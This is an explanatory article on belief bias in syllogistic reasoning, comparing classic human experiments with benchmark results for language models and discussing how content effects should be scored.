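# Logical form or familiar content: testing how language models reason with neutralised benchmarks

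## Logical form, content and belief

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers test how well the models reason with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many of these questions ask whether a conclusion follows from some premises. A model can answer them correctly without using logic, because the conclusion may be common knowledge or the question may have been in the text the model learned from. Neutralised benchmarks are meant to remove both kinds of help by changing what an argument is about while keeping its structure. The idea comes from the psychology of reasoning, where experiments on belief and logic date from the 1920s.

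Consider three arguments:

- All spaniels are dogs; all dogs are mammals; so all spaniels are mammals.
- All spaniels are fish; all fish are plants; so all spaniels are plants.
- All blargs are zimons; all zimons are glorps; so all blargs are glorps.

Most people would accept the conclusion about mammals before reading the premises. The conclusion about plants is absurd, and no one can have a prior opinion about the one about blargs. A reasoner who went by structure alone would judge all three arguments the same way, without needing to know what the subject words mean. Replacing those words with letters turns each argument into "All A are B; all B are C; so all A are C". This pattern is the argument's logical form. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. All three arguments are valid, including the one about plants, because validity does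 not require true premises.

Each of the three is a categorical syllogism, an argument type first described by Aristotle. It has two premises and a conclusion about three categories, one of which appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Every statement in it takes one of four shapes: "All S are P" (S ⊆ P), "No S are P" (S ∩ P = ∅), "Some S are P" (S ∩ P ≠ ∅) or "Some S are not P" (S \ P ≠ ∅). "Some" means "at least one, possibly all". Each of the three statements can take any of the four shapes, and the shared category can be placed in the premises in four ways, so there are 4³ × 4 = 256 forms, most of them invalid.

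Validity is one property of an argument and the believability of its conclusion is another, so there are four combinations. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an everyday example of each:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers. | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk. |
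| **Invalid** | All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects. |

The arguments about roses and mice have the same form, but few readers would be fooled by the one about mice. Its premises are true and its conclusion is false, which shows that the form doesn't guarantee a true conclusion from true premises. Finding such a counterexample is the usual way to prove a form invalid. A valid argument can reach a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, so the reader of a valid but unbelievable syllogism, such as the one about whales, generally meets something odd before reaching the conclusion.

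The robins and the mice are supporting items, in which judging by belief gives the logically correct answer. The whales and the roses are conflicting items, in which judging by belief gives the wrong answer. The blargs make a neutral item, in which belief favours neither answer. A content effect is any change in answers that comes from what a problem is about, while its form stays the same. Belief bias is the content effect in which people or models accept believable conclusions too often and reject unbelievable ones too often.

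All of this concerns deduction, which draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are. Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule or to a further case, as when someone who has seen only white swans expects the next one to be white. Abduction goes from an observation to the hypothesis that best explains it, as when someone sees wet streets and infers that it rained overnight. The benchmarks for language models use all three, although validity in the strict sense applies only to deduction. In induction and abduction, knowledge of the subject is often a legitimate part of the reasoning.

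### Belief against logic in human judgement

Later tests most closely copy the experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. Earlier psychologists had reported belief bias, but often with badly worded problems or without significance tests. A rival explanation was that people read "All A are B" as if it also meant "All B are A", and then reason correctly from the wrong premise. Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises of the types "No A are B" and "Some A are B", which mean the same when A and B are swapped.

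Their materials use two pairs of premises and two conclusions, with almost the same words throughout, to cover all four combinations of validity and believability. The premises "No cigarettes are inexpensive" and "Some addictive things are inexpensive" imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is believable. They do not imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people doubt. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises makes the doubtful conclusion valid and the believable one invalid.

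The participants were students at Plymouth Polytechnic. They read the premises in passages of about 80 words, written like newspaper articles on topics such as police dogs and smoking. The instructions told them to take everything in the passage as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table below gives the percentage of "yes" answers in each of the three experiments. Its last two rows show the answers of two hypothetical reasoners, one using only logical form and the other using only belief.

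| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| Form alone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In Experiment 1, students accepted 92% of believable conclusions, whether valid or invalid. Validity did affect their judgements of unbelievable conclusions, where they accepted 46% of the valid ones and 8% of the invalid ones. Across the three experiments, students were right on at least 87% of items where belief supported logic, but on only 27% to 48% of items where the two conflicted.

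Evans and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect. In Experiment 2, one group of 16 saw the premises without an article around them. They accepted 44% of the invalid but believable conclusions, compared with 63% to 75% in the other groups, but with groups this small the difference was not significant. For Experiment 3, the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress logical necessity and repeated the key sentence at the end. Belief bias still appeared, so it is hard to attribute to students misunderstanding the task.

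Belief impaired students' judgement more on invalid arguments than on valid ones, although in Experiment 3 this difference fell just short of significance. Recordings of the students' explanations give some idea why. When a conclusion was valid but unbelievable, students who mentioned both premises accepted it 79% of the time, compared with 31% for those who did not. Attention to the premises evidently helped there, but it made little difference when a conclusion was invalid but believable. Students wrongly accepted those conclusions 70% of the time when they mentioned both premises and 77% when they did not. There are two possible reasons, and the experiments could not establish which is right. One is that an invalid conclusion is often compatible with the premises, so a reader who checks finds no contradiction and relies on belief. The other is that the unbelievable sentences were only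 mildly unbelievable. On a seven-point scale, other students had rated them on average only about a point below the middle, but had rated the believable sentences near the top, so students may have been less inclined to reject the unbelievable ones than to accept the believable ones.

Later work supports the basic finding. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted. How belief affects reasoning is less settled. It might reduce people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, or it might only make them more willing to answer "valid" when they believe the conclusion. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, address a challenge to three decades of theory: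 the argument that the apparent loss of ability may be an artefact of how psychologists measured it.

### The selection task

The other human result behind the model tests comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule holds.

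The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant because the rule allows a consonant to be paired with an even number. "If P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q then not P", so only a card with P or a card with not-Q can expose a violation. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, report that five of the first 128 students to whom Wason gave the problem solved it, while 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone. Some of them, after turning over the 7 and finding an A on the back, still maintained that they had not needed to turn it.

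Now suppose the cards stand for people in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Most people see at once that they must check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, which are again the P card and the not-Q card. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments. The correct pair made up 19% of answers with abstract rules, 29% with everyday rules (about destinations and means of transport, for instance) and 64% with rules about what people may or must do, such as the drinking rule. These are shares of the four standard answers only, so they are somewhat higher than the true success rates.

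Part of the jump from 19% to 64% comes from differences other than familiar content. In the card version people have to find out whether a rule is true, while in the bar version they take the rule for granted and look for someone who is breaking it. The bar version also usually comes with a short story in which the participant is a police officer. Martín, Valiña and Evans (1999), in *The Role of Scenario, Deontic Conditionals and Problem Content*, tested these differences separately with 152 students in Santiago de Compostela. When the beer rule contained the word "must" and came with a story, 60% picked the card for the sixteen-year-old, compared with 34% without the story. An experiment from 1982 also suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. According to InThinking's *Cox and Griggs (1982)*, a teaching summary, 3% of 144 students solved the abstract version, 60% solved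 the drinking rule, and 43% solved an unfamiliar rule with the same "must" and ages, which said that people wearing blue must be over 19.

Anyone who builds a test for language models faces the same difficulty. If the realistic and abstract versions of a problem differ in wording, question and surrounding story, the researcher cannot tell how much the subject matter contributed to a gap between the two scores.

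### Three routes to a right answer

A language model that answers "valid" to the argument about robins may have got there in any of three ways.

A language model's training data may already include the test item. Wason's cards and the standard classroom syllogisms appear, with their solutions, in textbooks and on many web pages. A model trained on those pages can give the answer "A and 7" from memory, without reasoning. That answer would be wrong if the rule were about consonants instead of vowels. To guard against this, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, kept the designs of the classic experiments but wrote new problems.

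Or the model may respond to the conclusion. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Since most of what people write is believable, it will generally give "roses are flowers" a higher probability than "mice are insects", and that difference can affect its choice between "valid" and "invalid". In an earlier version of their study, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) suggest two ways in which training could produce this habit. The model could be copying the faulty inferences of the people who wrote its training text. Alternatively, relying on what is usually true could improve its predictions, in which case the habit would arise even if no human had ever made the mistake.

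The remaining route is the logical form, where the answer depends on "all", "no", "some" and "not", and on where each term recurs. Consistently replacing every subject word, even with meaningless strings of characters, should not change the answer. This is a claim about the model's behaviour and does not specify how the model works internally.

An ordinary benchmark score does not separate the effects of logical form, belief and recall. Suppose that 80 of 100 items are supporting, meaning that the conclusion's believability matches the argument's validity, and the other 20 are conflicting. A model that ignored the premises and called every believable conclusion valid and every unbelievable one invalid would score 80%. A model that went by form on a random half of the items and by belief on the rest would score 90%. So would a model that always went by form but made a mistake on one item in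 ten, regardless of content. On the conflicting items, however, the half-and-half model would be right 50% of the time and the other 90%. A model that had memorised the answers could score 100% on any mixture of items.

The distinction matters most to a person who wants a model to check an argument with a surprising conclusion, such as an unexpected experimental result or a reading of a contract that overturns the usual one. Content influences models much as it influences people, in that Lampinen and colleagues found more errors in unusual situations than in familiar ones. If a checker behaved like the students in Experiment 3 of Evans and colleagues, and half of the arguments it received were valid, its approval of an argument with a believable conclusion would raise the chance that the argument was valid only from 50% to about 58%. Its approval of an argument with a surprising conclusion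 would raise that chance to about 90%. But it would also reject 47% of the valid arguments for surprising conclusions, and a third of the arguments it rejected in that category would be valid. A checker that went by belief alone would reject every argument with a surprising conclusion, valid or not, so its user would learn only that the conclusion was surprising, which they already knew.

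## Testing with conclusions that agree or clash with belief

A test that sets belief against logic compares a model's accuracy on supporting and conflicting items. The comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise equally hard, but syllogisms vary widely in difficulty. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) reports figures from a review of human experiments, in which 90% of people drew a correct conclusion from "All B are A" and "Some C are B", but only 1% did from "All B are A" and "No C are B". If the conflicting items happened to use premises like the second pair, the researcher would find a large content effect even in a reasoner who ignored content.

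### How to build the items

The usual solution is to write items in sets of four that share their terms and, as far as possible, their wording. Lampinen and colleagues wrote twelve such sets. The valid, believable argument below is one of theirs, and the other three follow the same method:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No flowers are animals; all reptiles are animals; so no flowers are reptiles. | No animals are flowers; all reptiles are flowers; so no animals are reptiles. |
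| **Invalid** | No flowers are reptiles; all reptiles are animals; so no flowers are animals. | No reptiles are flowers; all flowers are animals; so no reptiles are animals. |

Both valid arguments have the form "No X are Y; all Z are Y; so no X are Z". The invalid ones differ only in the second premise, which is "all Y are Z". Every argument uses the same three nouns and the quantifiers "no", "all" and "no" in that order, so a rare word or an awkward quantifier cannot explain a difference between the cells. Lampinen and colleagues also left out statements of the type "Some X are not Y", because people and models both struggle with the extra negation.

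The premises need as much care as the conclusions. The valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion must have a false premise ("all reptiles are flowers"). The invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion doesn't need one, but it has one too ("all flowers are animals"). If both its premises were true, a reader could reject it at once, because true premises would have led to a false conclusion. The drawback is that every unbelievable conclusion now comes with a false premise, and either could cause a drop in accuracy.

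Next, other people should rate how believable the conclusions are. The researcher's own sense of what is absurd can be wrong, as it partly was for the Plymouth experiments, where raters found the "unbelievable" sentences only mildly so. Lampinen and colleagues wrote their items by intuition and then had participants rate statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a statement from a problem they had just solved, because accepting an argument might make its conclusion seem more plausible. *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2024) puts 50 of its 790 problems in a separate category, neither believable nor unbelievable, because the content was too specialised or its plausibility unclear, as in an argument about agnostics and Stoics. For a model, human ratings are only a proxy for what its training text makes likely, so a researcher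 can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether each conclusion is true.

The four cells should hold equal numbers of items. A model that always answers "valid" then scores 50% on both supporting and conflicting items. If the test contained only valid arguments, the same model would score 100%.

Finally, the question must be about validity, and using the word "valid" doesn't ensure that. In ordinary English a valid point is a reasonable or true one, so someone who calls the argument about reptiles and flowers invalid may only mean that it is silly. Lampinen and colleagues told people and models to assume that the first two sentences were true, and explained validity as "whether the conclusion follows from the first two sentences". The correct answer can also depend on an unstated assumption. "All unicorns are animals" implies "Some unicorns are animals" only if there are unicorns.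 Bertolazzi and colleagues follow the psychological literature in assuming that every category has members, but modern textbook logic does not, so a test should either avoid forms that depend on this assumption or state it.

### Lampinen and colleagues' three tasks

The 2022 version of the study by Lampinen and colleagues had no human participants. For the version published in 2024, they gave the same problems to people and to five models. These were DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022, and four models from 2023: the medium and large versions of Google's PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 (the large version with extra training in following instructions), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. All five are far weaker than current models, and they had to choose an answer without first writing out steps.

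The human data came from 625 people in the UK, who each answered one question from each of the three tasks online. Another 360 people later took part, with a 50 pence bonus for solving the Wason problem.

The first task was a one-step inference about a comparison, such as size. A supporting item begins "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are" and offers the endings "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". In the conflicting version, seas are smaller than puddles, so the correct ending is "bigger than seas", which is false in the real world. Content made no significant difference to accuracy for people or for any model. The published test statistics imply that people got over 97% of the supporting and conflicting items right, and Chinchilla about 92%. But when the researchers removed the instructions from the prompt, content had a much stronger effect on Chinchilla.

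On syllogisms, however, people and all five models were significantly more accurate on supporting items than on conflicting ones. Lampinen and colleagues show the accuracies only in charts, but their regression coefficients give the figures for three of the models. Each percentage below is based on 48 answers.

| Model | Supporting items (% correct) | Conflicting items (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
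| Chinchilla | 75 | 44 |
| PaLM 2, medium | 85 | 27 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92 | 50 |

Guessing would have produced 50% accuracy. On items where logic and belief conflicted, the medium PaLM 2 scored well below that, so most of its answers there followed belief. Flan-PaLM 2 had the highest accuracy of the three models but still did no better than chance on these items.

The models also erred in the same direction as people, tending to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. For people, GPT-3.5 and the two large PaLM 2 models, validity affected answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable, as it had for the Plymouth students. Chinchilla and the medium PaLM 2 showed no such difference. Even among items of the same type, the models tended to fail on the syllogisms that people failed on, and they were less confident about those that took people longer.

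A third version of the syllogisms used nonce words, and both people and models leaned slightly towards answering "valid". The lean was strong in Chinchilla and GPT-3.5, which favoured "valid" whatever the argument's form, while the PaLM models distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones fairly well. Reasoners therefore still tend to favour one answer when they have no beliefs about the content.

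This kind of response bias also depends on how the researcher determines a model's answer. Lampinen and colleagues compared each answer's probability after the full question with its probability after the instructions alone, and took the answer whose probability had risen most. When they simply took the more probable answer, several models called every argument valid. The models that still varied their answers continued to favour believable conclusions. Giving Chinchilla five solved examples reduced the content effect only a little. Changing the task weakened it more. When Chinchilla had to pick the right conclusion from a list of all the possible ones, it was fairly accurate whatever the content.

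For the Wason task, the researchers wrote twelve realistic rules, such as one requiring skydivers to have a parachute, and twelve arbitrary ones, such as "if the cards have a plural word then they must have a positive emotion". Everyone had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a random choice would be right 17% of the time. Most people did no better than that on either kind of rule, but those who spent more than 80 seconds did better on realistic rules. For a rule of average difficulty, the regression estimates their success rate at about 38% if the rule was realistic and 16% if it was arbitrary. The corresponding estimates are 88% and 13% for the large PaLM 2, and 73% and 11% for GPT-3.5, though the models' accuracy varied greatly from rule to rule. Chinchilla also did significantly better on realistic rules, while the advantage of the other two models fell just short of significance.

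The realistic rules came with a sentence of context that the arbitrary ones lacked, and that context may explain part of the gap. The models were also tested on two other sets of rules. One set recombined parts of different realistic rules, such as "If they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". Models solved these well above chance, and the PaLM 2 family solved them even more often than the sensible originals. The other set contradicted expectations, for instance by requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit, and accuracy there was generally close to chance. The models evidently coped with pointless rules about familiar things but did badly when a rule clashed with something they had learned.

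### More forms and more kinds of statement

Twelve sets of syllogisms cover few forms. Bertolazzi and colleagues used all 64 possible pairs of premises, and replaced the valid/invalid question with a choice among nine options: the eight statements that could link the two outer terms, and "Nothing follows". By their count, 27 of the pairs have at least one valid conclusion. They filled each form with ten triples of nested categories, such as siameses, cats and felines, and rearranged or exchanged terms to make the conclusions true or false. The models could write a short chain of thought before answering. The table shows four of the twelve models, two of them instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions).

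| Model | Valid, believable (% correct) | Valid, unbelievable (% correct) | "Nothing follows" is right (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 54 | 40 | 0.3 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 71 | 53 | 1 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, instruction-tuned | 78 | 65 | 30 |
| LLaMA-3 70B, instruction-tuned | 54 | 57 | 33 |

People in the earlier experiments averaged 45% on premises with a valid conclusion and 41% on premises without one. Most of the LLaMA models did worse when the correct conclusion was unbelievable, though the largest instruction-tuned one did not. The size of this gap depends on how the answers are marked. The models often wrote two or three conclusions, and Bertolazzi and colleagues gave credit if any of them was correct. When they counted only the first, LLaMA-3 8B scored 64% with believable conclusions and 57% with unbelievable ones, a gap of 7 points instead of 18.

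Belief has little to do with the near-zero scores in the last column. LLaMA-3 8B almost always produced some conclusion, and 83% of its errors on these items fit the atmosphere effect, an old psychological hypothesis that people choose a conclusion that resembles the premises. Two "all" premises suggest an "all" conclusion, and a "some" premise suggests a "some" conclusion. A reasoner that does this ignores the subject matter but still isn't reasoning logically. Replacing the nouns with nonsense would not reveal the problem, because the reasoner relies only on the words that remain, such as "all" and "some".

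Bertolazzi and colleagues then trained LLaMA-3 8B on syllogisms made of nonce words. Its accuracy rose to 95% on believable conclusions, 99% on unbelievable ones, and 97% when no conclusion followed, so training could remove the effect of content. Putting five nonsense examples in the prompt instead narrowed the gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions, but left the model almost unable to answer "Nothing follows". It is less clear whether the trained model had learned the rules of inference. Its accuracy on nonsense syllogisms fell from 99% with two premises to 85% with four, and the researchers say it may have learned a more sophisticated form of pattern matching.

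NeuBAROCO, the dataset of Ozeki and colleagues, has problems in both English and Japanese, with three possible answers: the conclusion follows from the premises, contradicts them or does neither. In English, GPT-4 was right on 76% of problems whose content agreed with common sense, 62% of those that violated it and 77% of those with letters in place of words. GPT-3.5 scored 56%, 37% and 55%. Accuracy in Japanese was also higher on problems that agreed with common sense than on those that violated it, at 77% against 61% for GPT-4.

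These figures are weaker evidence of belief bias than they look. NeuBAROCO counts a problem as violating common sense if any of its three statements does, including a premise. An invalid argument for an absurd conclusion therefore counts as violating, although belief supports the right answer. NeuBAROCO also does not balance the correct answers across the two groups. GPT-4 scored at least 85% when the conclusion followed from or contradicted the premises, but only 50% when it did neither, so a group with more problems of the last kind would look harder. The human results are another reason for caution, because 440 Japanese participants did better on a related multiple-choice test when the problems violated common sense (60%) than when they agreed with it (51%). This is the reverse of the usual effect, and a likely explanation is that the groups contained different logical forms.

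In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) moved from syllogisms to rules about whole statements. They inserted sentences about nested categories into nine such rules, and balanced valid and invalid arguments across believable and unbelievable conclusions. One rule, disjunctive syllogism, goes from "P or Q" and "not P" to "Q". It yields this valid argument with a plainly false conclusion: either all cats are felines or all cats are siameses; some cats are not felines; so all cats are siameses.

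They tested 11 models on this dataset, CounterLogic, and on five existing ones. Averaged over all six, accuracy was 72% when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted. The instructions told the models to use only the premises and ignore whether anything was factually correct. The gap was 27 points on a set of syllogisms but only about 6 on the basic CounterLogic problems. Within CounterLogic, the gap was minimal for "if P then Q; P; so Q" and exceeded 30 points for disjunctive syllogism, which involves negation. Longer chains of inference did not widen the gap, which counts against the idea that models lose track of long arguments when the content is strange.

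Like Bertolazzi and colleagues, Joishy and colleagues measured this gap only on valid arguments. A model could lose points on these either because it had become worse at logic or because it had become less willing to accept strange conclusions. Telling these causes apart requires testing invalid arguments too.

Common sense covers what people ought to do as well as what is true. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark on obligation and permission in which the content of each problem is commonsense ("It is not obligatory to eat breakfast"), counter-commonsense ("It is not obligatory to care for your children") or nonsense ("It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet"). One task uses single-step inferences, for instance from "not obligatory to do A" to "permitted not to do A". The paper's averages for this task slightly disadvantage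 the counter-commonsense and nonsense versions, because they include a hard inference pattern that has no commonsense version. The table below therefore averages the detailed results over the ten patterns that all three versions share, with 20 problems per pattern.

| Model | Commonsense (% correct) | Counter-commonsense (% correct) | Nonsense (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 77 | 90.5 |
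| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 79 | 87.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79 | 74 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.5 | 82 | 82.5 |
| Phi-4 | 88 | 77 | 85.5 |

All five models did better on commonsense than on counter-commonsense content. (The paper presents Phi-4 as an exception, but its summary table swaps that model's two figures.) Nonsense content affected the models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B did even worse on it than on counter-commonsense content, while GPT-4o-mini did better on it than on the other two versions. The pattern was less regular on a second task, which had two premises, and Llama-3.3-70B scored about 71% on all three versions of that task.

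Belief bias explains only part of this. It should make invalid arguments easier to reject when their content is absurd. However, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% to 67% on the valid patterns and from 100% to 92.5% on the invalid ones, which suggests a more general difficulty with odd subject matter. Some of the errors are also debatable. According to the answer key, "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected this, reasoning that a choice is optional, and many English speakers would agree. An item with a sound logical form can still be flawed if one of its phrases means something else in context.

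### Is it a mistake to use belief?

In all these tests, letting belief change the answer counts as an error. Yet people are usually right to suspect a flaw in an argument for a startling conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues mention accounts in which content effects are a sensible adaptation to limited time and memory, since most of the situations people reason about are familiar and believable.

This defence works for someone deciding what to believe. They should not accept that no animals are reptiles merely because the argument for it is valid, since the false conclusion shows that at least one premise is false. But the question was whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and the instruction to assume that the premises are true makes doubts about them irrelevant.

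Beliefs can also help a reader judge validity. A reader who knows that the premises are true and the conclusion is false has a counterexample, and is right to call the argument invalid. But a true conclusion doesn't show that an argument is valid, because invalid arguments can have true conclusions. The most common error of both people and models is to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable.

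A subtler version of the defence appeals to the reader's own fallibility. Let *r* be the probability that the reader judges the form of an argument correctly, and *b* the share of valid arguments among those with similarly surprising conclusions. If the form looks valid, the probability that it is valid is

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)).

With *r* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, the probability that the argument is valid is about 31%, so the reader should answer "invalid" even though the argument looked valid. With *r* = 0.99 it is 92%, and the reader should answer "valid". The reader should let belief overrule an apparently valid form only when *b* is smaller than 1 − *r*, the reader's error rate. The same reasoning can justify accepting an argument that looks invalid but has a believable conclusion, if invalid arguments for such conclusions are rarer than the reader's errors.

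In a balanced test *b* is one half, so belief carries no information about validity. But nobody tells the test-taker that, and a test-taker instructed to assume the premises can still misread the form. Relying on belief may therefore be a reasonable strategy for a test-taker that is poor at recognising logical form. The medium PaLM 2 may be an example, since it averaged only 56%, with 85% on supporting syllogisms and 27% on conflicting ones. This explanation is much less plausible for a model that judges the same forms correctly when the words are meaningless. On the obligation patterns, GPT-4o got 90.5% of the nonsense problems right, which suggests an error rate of about one in ten, but absurd content lowered its accuracy by about another 13 points.

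The instructions also differ in how strictly they exclude background knowledge. Those used by Lampinen and colleagues and by Joishy and colleagues leave no room to doubt the premises. Bertolazzi and colleagues asked for the conclusion that "logically follows", but did not tell the models to treat the premises as true. For their obligation problems, Ozeki and colleagues asked only whether the hypothesis "follows", which in everyday use can allow for background knowledge. Using common sense is more defensible on those problems than after an instruction to ignore the facts.

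Someone who wants an argument checked can benefit from knowing both whether its conclusion is believable and whether it follows from the premises, as long as the two judgements stay separate. Joishy and colleagues tried a prompt that first asks the model whether the conclusion is factually believable and then whether it follows. This raised average accuracy by 4 points and halved the accuracy gap between conclusions that agree with belief and those that clash with it, from 14 points to 7.

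## Scoring the effect of content

Every test of belief against logic produces the same raw data: the percentage of arguments that a person or model accepts as valid in each of the four combinations of validity and believability. Researchers condense these percentages in different ways, and the same answers can amount to a large content effect by one measure and none by another. Take an invented model that accepts the following percentages:

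| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 96 | 80 |
| **Invalid** | 40 | 8 |

The model is correct when it accepts a valid argument or rejects an invalid one. It is therefore right on 96% and 92% of the supporting items, an average of 94%, and on 80% and 60% of the conflicting items, an average of 70%. The simplest measure of the content effect is the difference between these averages, which here is 24 points.

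### Indices built from acceptance rates

Psychologists have traditionally started from the acceptance rates themselves. If VB stands for the percentage of valid, believable arguments that a reasoner accepts, and VU, IB and IU for the other three percentages, the usual indices are:

- logic index: (VB + VU) − (IB + IU) = 176 − 48 = 128
- belief index: (VB + IB) − (VU + IU) = 136 − 88 = 48
- interaction index: (VU − IU) − (VB − IB) = 72 − 56 = 16

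Each index measures one of the findings that Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) include in the belief bias effect in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*. People accept more valid arguments than invalid ones, accept more believable conclusions than unbelievable ones, and are more accurate overall when the conclusion is unbelievable. For the Plymouth students in Experiment 1 of Evans and colleagues, the indices are 38, 130 and 38. Belief affected the students' answers much more than logic did, whereas the invented model relies mainly on logic.

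The belief index is exactly twice the simple measure. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, give the algebra. Accuracy on invalid arguments is 100 minus the acceptance rate, so accuracy on supporting items minus accuracy on conflicting items is

½[VB + (100 − IU)] − ½[VU + (100 − IB)] = ½[(VB + IB) − (VU + IU)].

The right-hand side is the acceptance rate for believable conclusions (68% for the invented model) minus the rate for unbelievable ones (44%). The apparent difference in accuracy is therefore a difference in how often the model answers "valid".

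A model that reasons perfectly has a content effect of zero, but so does a model that answers "valid" to everything, because it accepts 100% of both kinds of conclusion. A model that guesses at random also has an effect of zero on average. Reports of a content effect should therefore include accuracy and the overall acceptance rate. The invented model has an accuracy of 82% and accepts 56% of the arguments, on a test where half are valid.

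A model that always gives the same answer is also guaranteed a score of zero only when the four cells have equal weight. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and counted the nonsense versions as unbelievable. Their totals imply 18 valid and believable problems, 58 valid and unbelievable, 20 invalid and believable, and 64 invalid and unbelievable. A model that called every problem invalid would be right on 64 of the 82 supporting items but only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones, for an effect of 52 points. The largest effect in the study, 47 points, was for Llama 3.2 3B, whose published scores imply that it called about 91% of the problems invalid. Gemma 3 27B called nearly three quarters of them valid and had an effect of −14. Much of what the study presents as belief bias in these two models may be response bias. Weighting the four cell accuracies equally would have avoided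 this problem.

### The objection to difference scores

Dube and colleagues object that subtracting acceptance rates can make a change in willingness to answer "valid" look like a change in ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. They instead use signal detection theory, in which the reasoner forms a noisy impression of each argument's strength and answers "valid" when that impression exceeds a threshold. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. Ability is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations and written d′. Belief might reduce this distance, or only lower the threshold for believable conclusions.

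If the impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the acceptance rate for valid arguments, F is the rate for invalid ones, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the invented model, d′ is z(0.96) − z(0.40) = 2.00 on believable conclusions and z(0.80) − z(0.08) = 2.25 on unbelievable ones. Suppose belief had moved only the threshold, leaving d′ at 2.00 for both. A model that still accepted 8% of the invalid, unbelievable arguments would then accept about 73% of the valid ones, instead of 80%. Its interaction index would be about 8, even though it was equally good at judging both kinds of argument. About half the original 16 points could therefore arise without any difference in ability.

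To find out which account fits people better, Dube and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer. This let them plot acceptance of valid arguments against acceptance of invalid ones at many thresholds. Using difference scores means assuming that this plot is a straight line, but it was curved, as signal detection theory predicts. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief changes only the threshold. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes also favour this explanation in *Belief bias is response bias* (2019). However, Rotello and Heit mention a 2013 study in which belief also affected how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, when more able participants had unlimited time to judge complex syllogisms.

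A shift in the threshold for answering "valid" can produce an apparent content effect even when beliefs play no part. Dube and colleagues gave two groups the same abstract problems, half of them valid, but told one group that 85% were valid and the other that 15% were. Rotello and Heit then analysed the answers as if the first group had seen believable conclusions and the second unbelievable ones. Accuracy was 74% on items where this assigned believability matched validity and 44% where it conflicted, a content effect of 30 points.

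Poddar and colleagues defend the simple measure by arguing that the curve is not a concern, because their models gave only one-word answers without confidence ratings. Some psychologists have likewise argued, from reanalyses of older data, that the line is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid". But leaving out ratings does not itself make the line straight. It gives the researcher only one point for each type of conclusion, which is too few to tell a straight line from a curve.

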